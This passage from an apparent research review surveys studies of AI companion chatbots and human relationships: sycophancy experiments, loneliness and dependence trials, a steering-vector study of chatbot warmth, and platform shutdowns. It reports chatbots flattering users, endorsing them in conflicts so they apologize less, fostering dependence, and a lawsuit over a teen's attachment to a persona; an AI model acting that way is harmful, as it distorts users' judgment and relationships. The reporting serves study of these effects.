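Nearly all of the 15 heavy Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, though many rejected having to choose between the two. One said that his Replika and a future partner would be "more like a complement than a competition." The woman who rarely left home because of her disability made a plan with her Replika to text it for help when she was out, and she began to go out more. But the divorced man stopped looking for dates as soon as he met his Replika.

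The survey half of that study compared 103 Replika users with 101 ChatGPT users. Replika users rated their chatbot's personhood higher (3.5 on a seven-point scale, against 2.3 for ChatGPT users) and reported far more love for it (6.6 out of 10, against 2.4). If a companion counts toward the standard only when it seems like a person, Replika users' standards should have risen more. The survey can't test this because it had no questions about what users expected of other people. Even with such questions, the two groups would be hard to compare, because Replika users were also more depressed, less educated and poorer, and any of these differences could affect how satisfying they found their relationships.

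All of this evidence is people's own explanations of how they changed. Those who volunteer to discuss an AI partner may have had unusually good or bad experiences. Many people also learn what they want from a partner between 18 and 25, with or without a chatbot. Chen and Hiniker say their findings aren't evidence of cause and effect.

### Standards that protect and standards nobody could meet

A higher comparison level can spoil a decent friendship, but it can also help someone leave a bad relationship. Suppose another woman grew up with parents who ignored her, and she expects very little, say a 2. Her boyfriend reads her messages and mocks her friends, and she rates him at 3. Her rating is above her standard, so by the formula she is satisfied. If an AI companion raises her standard to 5, she becomes dissatisfied, with good reason, and that would help her leave him.

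Whether an increase in expectations is good for someone therefore depends on what the new standard requires, not on the size of the increase. A reasonable test is whether a considerate person could meet the standard while having a job, bad moods and needs of their own. Many people can listen when a partner is upset, refrain from threats, and accept that a partner has friends. Nobody can fully meet the norm of devotion, and even real servants didn't.

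One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, whose mother had never known how to comfort him, wanted a partner who could do so when he was exhausted from work. That is a lot to ask every evening, but a loving person could often manage it. He also wished for a partner who was "a little more obedient", because he had created his AI companion and it accepted him unconditionally. He knew this was unrealistic but said he couldn't help wishing for it.

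Other standards can be met, but only by very few people. The companion from the novel was also a chief executive with a sports car and a mansion, and for a time the woman who dated it thought such a man might be easy to find. She was wrong about how many such men there are, and using a dating app could quickly correct that. Expecting obedience is harder to correct because it is a mistake about what another person owes you.

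Contact with other people may keep users' expectations of them realistic. One participant, who had an AI partner but kept up her human relationships, thought having both gave her a clearer sense of "what people can and cannot realistically do". If she is right, companions carry the most risk for users who see few other people, though these users may also benefit most from company.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

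*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experimental test of the comparison-level idea. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems with a chatbot twelve times over three weeks, and the fourth had no chatbot. One chatbot agreed with the user, one stayed neutral, and one challenged the user's reasoning. All three ran on GPT-4o, and none remembered earlier conversations.

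People with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others and felt about equally well understood by the people around them. But people with the agreeable chatbot felt almost as well understood by the AI as by humans, with a difference of only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

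The comparison-level model predicts roughly this pattern. What participants got from other people apparently stayed the same, but it satisfied them less once a chatbot gave them nearly as much. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, while feeling understood by the AI did not account for it on its own. This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The researchers assigned people to chatbots but did not directly control the size of the gap, so something else about the agreeable chatbot could have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

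A rival explanation is that the chatbot took the user's side in quarrels and so made friends and relatives look worse. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and they considered that person's perspective no less. Repeated conversations might still have that effect.

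The difference in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a point or 0.2 standard deviations. Because the comparison is between two kinds of AI, the agreeable chatbot may have lowered people's satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it by helping them see a problem from several sides. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because agreement could do the most harm there. The agreeable chatbot gave advice, but it had no memory and did not claim to love anyone. A companion that remembers its user for a year could have a larger effect, or users might keep it in a separate category from their friends.

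An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that expectations can shift quickly. The researchers asked 592 people to describe a personal problem and name someone they would normally take it to. Each person then discussed the problem with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, those who used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). Someone can therefore skip talking to a friend because they have already discussed the problem with a chatbot, even if the friend meets their standards.

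When 500 people tried all three chatbot styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Whom people would rather confide in

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that choices of confidant are path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones more likely. For example, someone asking a chatbot for help with a tense email might mention being hurt and get a kinder answer than expected. The next time something hurts, they are more likely to turn to the chatbot.

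Their main evidence is a trial conducted with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked with ChatGPT for five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a human or an AI. The trial also measured loneliness and dependence.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
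|---|---|---|
| Personal | down 10.3% | up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | down 5.4% | up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | little change | little change |

The group that discussed non-personal topics also used ChatGPT every day for four weeks and answered the same question twice. If time, practice with the software or repeated questioning had caused the shift, this group should have shifted too, so talking about personal matters is the likely cause. Nobody had instructed the chatbot to give emotional support, so the shift didn't require a companion persona.

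The trial shows less about what people expect of one another. It asked participants to compare AI with humans, and someone can come to prefer an AI confidant because it was better than they expected, without changing their opinion of their friends. If participants had to choose between the two, more votes for the AI would necessarily mean fewer for humans. Shi and colleagues also point out that a stated preference may not match behavior. A person might say in a survey that they would rather talk to ChatGPT, then call their sister instead.

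They expect the shift to reinforce itself, since people who confide in one another less get less practice at it. That is plausible, but two measurements a month apart can't show whether the change continues, levels off or fades once the daily conversations stop.

### Quarrels and apologies

A companion could also damage a friendship directly, without raising the user's standards for friends. If it persuades a user not to apologize after a quarrel, the friendship itself may soon get worse.

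In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI's agreement affects people's willingness to make up after a conflict. In two of their three experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a sycophantic or a critical model.

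| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got agreement with people who got criticism. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who got agreement apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who got criticism. This may be partly because the agreeable replies mentioned the other person or that person's point of view less often.

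The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. People know much more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, so a chatbot's opinion may count for less. Even there, the researchers measured people's intentions just after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone later apologized.

The design also doesn't show which of the two replies caused the effect. One endorsed the user and the other disapproved, and there was no neutral reply. Agreement may have made people stubborn, or criticism may have made them sorry. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. In many of the disputes, people also generally agreed that the user was wrong. But someone whose partner bullies them may apologize too readily, and could benefit from being told that they did nothing wrong.

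In the first experiment, the researchers wrote some replies in a warm, human-like style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. The replies' endorsement affected whether people felt in the right and wanted to make up, while warmth made no significant difference. An affectionate companion therefore need not discourage apologies, unless training for warmth has also made it more sycophantic.

### A trial that found no change in social life

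In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared a companion app with a nonsocial activity. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health at any point. The social health questionnaire includes questions on whether people feel they belong and how they feel about what they do with others, so a marked drop in satisfaction should have shown up. The groups also didn't differ in how much they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships with family and friends.

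On days 7 and 14, Replika users agreed more strongly than the word-game players that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company right then, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. If the companion had made other people seem not worth the trouble, this score might have fallen. But the questions didn't specify human company, so the Replika users may have wanted more time with Replika instead.

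Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, usually for the better. This fits the idea that a companion affects someone's view of people only to the extent that it seems like a person. However, the people who saw it as humanlike didn't score differently on social health. The word-game players also showed the same correlation, but weaker, and some of them attributed a mind to the game. Part of the pattern may therefore come from people who give generous answers to any question.

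This result and the fall in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found can both be right. With about 78 people in each group, a trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, but only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, which would take nearly 400 people per group to detect reliably. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion, and ten minutes a day is much less than the whole days that one of Chen and Hiniker's participants spent talking to hers. The trial does make it unlikely that a few minutes of Replika a day would make most people noticeably less satisfied with their friends within three weeks.

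## Dependence, loneliness and time with other people

Guingrich and Graziano found that people who used Replika for three weeks were neither more nor less lonely than people who played word games for the same period. Other researchers have reported that companions ease loneliness, or that heavy users are lonelier than light ones. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in timing and design. Short experiments compare how people feel just before and just after a conversation, while trials lasting several weeks can show whether people have become less lonely in general. The longest studies follow people who choose how much to use a companion, so it is hard to separate the effects of companions from the reasons people use them.

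### Relief after fifteen minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities. Participants rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale, using statements such as "I feel left out".

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
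| Talking with a chatbot that posed as a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking with a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

All three kinds of conversation reduced loneliness, while the small drop after YouTube could have been chance. The companion did about as well as the human partner, but that partner was a stranger from the same online work site, who is easier to match than a friend. Each group had only 32 to 58 people. Many recruits had failed a comprehension check, and most of those who talked to the disguised chatbot realized what it was.

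In a longer experiment, 314 people talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Companion users' loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each session. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week, at about the same pace in both groups. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt like someone checking in. There is therefore little sign that the relief from each session with the companion built up over the week.

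The researchers also tested whether the companion's manner affected how much it reduced loneliness. They gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4: a caring companion called Jessie, an assistant instructed to be formal and unemotional, or a limited chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the limited chatbot. On a 100-point scale of how heard people felt, Jessie scored 71, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12.

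This is good evidence that a caring manner makes people feel less lonely right away. Some of the difference may come from the interface, since users of the colder chatbots saw "Processing your request, please wait" while the others saw "Jessie is writing".

### Two weeks with a stranger

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues that tested whether the relief lasts. Every day for two weeks, 296 first-semester university students texted another first-year student, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. They filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the experiment and again on day 15.

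Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students felt less bad after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after journaling, but after two weeks the chatbot users were no less lonely than the journal writers. This is compatible with the week-long experiment, in which the relief also came during the conversations.

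Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. But students were more likely to return empathy to a person, and Li suspects that giving support matters as much as getting it. With a chatbot, she told UBC News, "you never have the chance to give something back". Hoffer described the lady's companion as a way to receive sympathy without returning any. If Li is right, that one-sidedness keeps a companion's sympathy from curing loneliness.

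The experiment didn't test that explanation directly, and there is a simpler one. Metko, who summarized the study for a newsletter, mentions that the human pairs met in person at the start. Each of those students gained an acquaintance on campus, someone they could have lunch with. Sam could not offer that, however well it wrote. In the week after the study, students were more than twice as likely to keep writing to a human partner as to Sam.

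### A month of ChatGPT and a year of surveys

The 28-day trial with OpenAI that showed a shift in preference toward AI confidants also measured loneliness and dependence (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers assigned each participant a type of topic and a way of talking with ChatGPT: by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more expressive and emotionally responsive voice. Participants used it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from one minute to almost 28.

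At the end of the month, people were slightly less lonely than at the start but spent slightly less time with others. Every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could have caused either change. Heavier users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose friend moved away in week two might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

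Comparisons between the assigned groups are more informative, and they don't suggest that warmth simply increases dependence. At the same amount of daily use, people with the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage faded among heavy users. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent at the end than those who chose their own topics.

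The phrase "at the same amount of daily use" needs some caution because the expressive voice led people to talk longer, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 by text. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while someone who spoke for ten minutes was closer to average. Matching the two groups on time means comparing different kinds of people, which partly undoes the random assignment.

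Dunigan Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year. 404 Media reports that people who used chatbots more were lonelier later, and that lonelier people later used chatbots more. Both links were small and about the same size. Apparently either change could come first, so lonely people seeking out chatbots can't fully explain why users are lonely. Folk would not call it a spiral, because some other change in a person's life could lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. He compared chatbots to "social junk food", which is pleasant at the time but not very nourishing.

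### A year on Character.AI

In most of these studies, researchers recruited people and gave them a chatbot. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) instead surveyed 1,131 US adults who already used Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

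People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, and people who did so reported lower well-being. This link was stronger among those who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. Among Character.AI users as a whole, however, heavier use was associated with higher well-being. Many of them used the chatbots for entertainment, and someone who writes an adventure story with a chatbot may simply be enjoying it.

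A single survey can't show whether chatbot companionship lowers well-being or whether unhappy people seek it out. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, therefore surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, with 1,182 participants at the start and 439 at the follow-up. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed to them.

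Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. They were also more likely to use chatbots for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how they had used chatbots at the start. At the follow-up, people who engaged more with chatbots spent less time with others in person. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent about 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations less time with people (β = −0.14 to −0.17). People who spent less time with others also tended to have lower well-being.

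These results fit displacement, the replacement of time with people by time with a machine. To estimate how much displacement could matter, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. It multiplies the two steps:

chatbot use to time with people (−0.17) × time with people to well-being (about 0.14) ≈ −0.02

So a user one standard deviation above average in intensity would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. If the effect is real, it is very small for any one person but could add up across millions of users.

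The mediation result doesn't establish that chatbot use lowers well-being by displacing time with people. Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only at the follow-up, in the same questionnaire as later chatbot use and well-being. If a woman moved to a new city halfway through the year, she might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot in the evenings. Her answers would fit the displacement model, even though the move caused all three. A mediation model assumes an order of causes, and its output looks much the same when the real order is different. Baseline chatbot use also had no significant direct link to well-being a year later; the two were linked indirectly, through continued use.

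Another difficulty is that only 37% of participants came back, mostly because nearly 60% of the original group had stopped using the recruitment site. About nine in ten of those still on the site returned. But people who had used chatbots most intensively and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Heavy users who were doing well were therefore the most likely to drop out, which could make heavy use look worse than it is.

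The researchers tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which uses people's answers to the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning, then adjusts the results. The method can correct for differences that the survey recorded, but its correction for anything else rests on assumptions. For example, it would be hard to allow for someone who gave up paid surveys because of a new job and new friends.

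### Giving up AI for two weeks

Researchers can get around some of these problems by taking AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

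Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also saw people in person more often and felt more supported. They worked about as many hours as the others, and their general mood didn't change. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

These people mostly did not use ChatGPT as a companion. 84% of them used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Displacement may therefore not require devotion. Someone who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken has no reason to call their mother about it, and loses whatever else they would have talked about. In written answers, about 8% of the fourteen-day group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions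 that they would otherwise have asked an AI. About 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which suggests that part of the benefit came from less time on a screen.

The result warrants caution because participants knew what they were giving up, and some may have expected to feel better. The fourteen-day group could earn $80 for abstaining, while the one-day group could earn less than $6, and more people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the fourteen-day group (14%). Zhao and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found, so the effect's exact size is uncertain. In the written answers, 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

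The effect on loneliness didn't depend on how much time people normally spent with AI each day, but it was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts. This fits better with a gradual change of habit, in which people stop thinking of a colleague or a sister as someone to ask, than with the idea that every hour with a chatbot takes an hour from friends.

### Who is most at risk

Many researchers worry most about people who have few others in their lives. Zhang and colleagues found that such people were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and to tell them personal things. In the survey, companions did not appear to make up for a lack of friends, since a small social circle seemed to matter no less to the well-being of people who used chatbots this way. In the 28-day trial, people who socialized little at the start socialized even less at the end if they had discussed personal topics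 with ChatGPT.

Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of vulnerability in other characteristics. Participants who had used companion apps before the trial, or who trusted ChatGPT more, became more dependent on it. Those who tend to form strong attachments, or to avoid their own emotions, were lonelier at the end. Older participants were slightly more dependent. The researchers describe these patterns as exploratory because they tested many characteristics and assigned none of them to participants.

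Isolated people may also have the most to gain, because a companion can't displace visits they wouldn't have had. A housebound widower who would otherwise watch television may lose no time with other people by spending an hour with a companion, while a shy student may use that hour to avoid the people down the hall. Dunn makes a similar point about Li's experiment, that students have many chances to meet people and isolated older adults have few. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, discusses a survey in which 90% of student Replika users were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student groups. The review treats companions as a possible lifeline for students in acute distress.

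Isolated people are more exposed to any effects companion AIs have, because they are more likely to use them for company. But these studies don't show whether an hour with a companion harms isolated people more than it harms others. None of the trials specifically recruited people with almost no social contact.

Averages can also hide rare but severe harm. Nguyen and colleagues cite the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. In a lawsuit, his mother alleges that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrawn from other activities. The trials described here enrolled adults or university students, and they are too small to estimate how often such cases occur.

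### Attachment, habit and addiction

Researchers also disagree about what to call a strong bond with a companion. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between children and their caregivers. In this theory, an attached child stays close to the caregiver, turns to them when frightened, protests when they leave, and explores more boldly knowing they are there. Some companion users show part of this pattern. The disabled woman whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed went out more once she had arranged to text her Replika for help, which resembles a child exploring from a secure base. But one case can't show that the bond works the same way, or that it is common.

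Addiction is a stronger claim still, because it implies that someone has lost control over their use and continues although it damages their health, work or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks after the Replika trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, which counts against calling companions inherently addictive. But people who choose a companion may respond quite differently from the trial's recruits.

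Nguyen and colleagues looked for dependence in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, after removing pure role-play. They separated ordinary reliance, such as seeking comfort after a bad day, from overreliance, in which use becomes compulsive, crowds out other relationships or weakens the user's own judgment. Behavior relevant to overreliance appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in only about 10% of the users' messages. Harm was visible in 12 conversations (10.5%).

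Much of the behavior that worries researchers thus occurred without visible harm. A transcript shows only part of a person's life, though. It may include a man's fifth request for reassurance that evening but not the dinner invitation he turned down. People who donate their chats may also have less to hide than those who refuse. These studies give good reason to think that some users become dependent on a companion, but they do not establish addiction or attachment in Bowlby's full sense.

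### An experiment that varied the warmth

To test whether devotion itself causes any of this, researchers would have to vary a companion's devotion and keep everything else the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came closest in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, that differed in how strongly they tried to form a relationship with the user. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

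The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and they trained a vector, a direction in those numbers, that separates friend-like replies from cold, formal ones. They added the vector while the model wrote, scaled by a multiplier from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). At the warm end, the model joked, talked about feelings and experiences it claimed to have, and expressed interest in the user.

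People who used the warm versions felt 6 points sadder out of 100 when conversations ended than people who used the cold versions. They also felt 10 points better understood and were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But using a warm version for four weeks made no detectable difference to emotional health, or to a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough that an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

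People also rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the same period, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using the distinction in addiction research between liking and wanting. People with an addiction can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

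By this measure, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. If the conversations are also about emotional matters, they estimate one more for every 11. The researchers call the pattern a signal of dependency, which is reasonable if it isn't taken as a diagnosis, since it is based on changes in people's ratings over four weeks and doesn't show that anyone had lost control of their use.

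Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate level of warmth, a multiplier of about +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. A company that adjusted its companion to keep users would therefore probably stop well short of total devotion. The researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.3, already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

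The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal lives or British politics. Personal conversations increased reliance by almost 9 points, more than the model's warmth did. They also left people with slightly worse emotional health than political conversations did, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate study, in which people used the AI only once, suggests that this was because political conversations helped a little, not because personal ones did harm. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

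Kirk and colleagues' trial is thus the best evidence that an affectionate manner causes some dependence, and De Freitas and colleagues' comparison of three chatbots is the best evidence that it causes immediate relief. Neither tests the whole norm of devotion. Both mainly compared a warm chatbot with a deliberately cold one, so some of the difference may come from the coldness. Both also gave everyone in the comparison the same limited access. Constant availability, loyalty and the absence of competing needs could each have effects that neither experiment could detect. To test availability, researchers could give people who want a companion one of two equally warm chatbots, one that replies all night and one that stops at eleven.

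## When the companion changes or disappears

A companion is available at any hour only while a company keeps it running. The model usually runs on the company's servers, which also store the companion's saved information about its user. New model versions, safety rules, prices and laws can change what the companion says or who can use it. Replika's maker can promise that it will always be there, but neither the character nor the user decides whether it stays available.

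*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) covers 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a platform ended or altered companions that people were already using. In 11 of them, a character, a model or the whole service disappeared. In the rest, the companion remained but the company changed the model, removed a feature, narrowed the permitted topics or limited how people could reach it. Chai, for example, experimented with showing only the last 14 days of a chat, and users objected because they liked to reread older conversations. Safety or legal compliance was a reason in 15 cases, business circumstances in 11 and ordinary product development in five. Unless users lost all access, a case was included only if they had complained, so the list doesn't measure how often people accept a change without complaining.

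A large user base doesn't guarantee that a companion will last. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the company would close the platform if nobody made a suitable bid. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company chose a buyer in December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration and is to keep the platform running. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts and that state regulators are contesting it before a court hearing.

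### Jibo, Replika, Moxie and GPT-4o

Amazon and Google had launched their own home assistants by the time Jibo, the robot advertised as "one of the family", reached customers. In 2019 its owners learned that its servers would shut down and that it would lose many of its functions. Hester describes a campaign to save it, attempts to reverse-engineer it and many heartfelt posts, but nobody counted the owners who simply put theirs away.

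On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide without warning. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

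In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used software to classify the tone and emotion of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. People were also posting four times as much, so the negative share rose less steeply, from about a quarter to 38%. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. They also read 100 of the posts that the software had labeled sad. Sixty-five did express sadness, and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

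Users have given similar accounts after complete shutdowns. When the companion app Soulmate closed with about a week's notice, Jaime Banks collected written responses from 58 users. According to Do and colleagues, most reported a complicated emotional loss, often describing it as a literal or metaphorical death, and tried to recreate the companion elsewhere.

Moxie was a robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Its maker, Embodied, shut down after a funding round collapsed. A five-year-old is unlikely to understand that reason. Embodied gave notice and released OpenMoxie, which lets the robot's basic functions work without the company's cloud service. A case study cited by Do and colleagues found that the shutdown put a heavy emotional and technical burden on families. The case study can't show how many children were upset or for how long.

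In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed access to GPT-4o, which some users regarded as a friend. It soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) summarizes a later paper in which De Freitas and his team compared the August change with Replika's. They classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum and from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum.

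The starting figure for Replika is about half that in the earlier paper, so the size of the increase depends partly on how researchers classify posts. The ChatGPT figures also mix different complaints. A study of the protest against GPT-4o's removal, which Do and colleagues discuss, found that users wanted the model back for practical as well as emotional reasons.

### Whether it is still the same companion

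After the 2023 update, Replika users could still talk to their companion. De Freitas and colleagues think many grieved anyway because it no longer seemed to be the same individual. They call this identity discontinuity. They draw on research into how people judge whether someone with a degenerative brain disease is still the same person. In that research, changes in moral character and personality affected these judgments more than memory loss did. If people judge companions the same way, a companion that turns cold would seem less like the same individual than one that forgets a birthday.

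To test this, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine either that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested or that the companion had not changed. Mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. Some participants also read that they could restore the old version. This lowered mourning for the cold companion to 39 but raised it to 16 for the unchanged one, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

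In another experiment, 302 users imagined their companion staying the same or improving. Mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 when it became able to talk with over 8,000 other people and be deeply in love with over 600 of them. In that last update, users lost only the companion's exclusive loyalty. These apps already use one model to talk with many users at once, but there is little reason for the characters to mention it.

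Participants who thought the companion had changed its identity also expected to mourn more. That fits the explanation that users grieve because the companion seems to have become someone else, but the researchers measured both judgments in the same questionnaire and didn't vary them separately. Users may instead have missed being loved. People grieve when a partner rejects them, even though they know the partner is the same person.

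*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users can overlook some differences after an update, but are more likely to conclude that the companion is gone when several features they recognize it by change at once and they can't explain the differences away. The theory still needs testing. Events in China in 2026 gave many users reason to judge whether their companions were gone.

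### China's withdrawn companions

In April 2026, Chinese agencies issued rules, effective July 15, for AI services that simulate a human personality in sustained emotional interaction. Several large companies withdrew the characters users had created, and varied in how much chance they gave users to save their chats. Specialist apps such as Maoxiang and Xingye continued with new restrictions.

| Service | Withdrawal date | Access to old chats |
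|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | June 30 | No longer displayed after the withdrawal, so users had to save copies beforehand |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | July 10 or 15, depending on the notice | Ended with the withdrawal, with export possible beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | July 15 | Viewing and saving until October 15, according to the company's notice |

*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how users reacted on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. The researchers searched for posts from April 10 to August 10 and found 4,035 with images. A language model, whose labels had matched human judgments on 94.5% of a test sample, classified 1,556 as relevant. The researchers drew 120 of these at random, with quotas for date, length and number of comments. Thirty-one had disappeared by the time the researchers collected the discussions, which left 89 posts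 with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. They read and coded these by hand, then looked for common themes.

Many users tried to rescue their companions by copying chat histories and character descriptions into other apps, or by building their own setups. The copies often disappointed them. One user found that the transferred companion referred to events that had never happened. Another said the companion's manner had changed, and it felt like losing a lover a second time. But some transfers succeeded. One user rebuilt the character, the model and the shared memories elsewhere and felt that the companion had returned.

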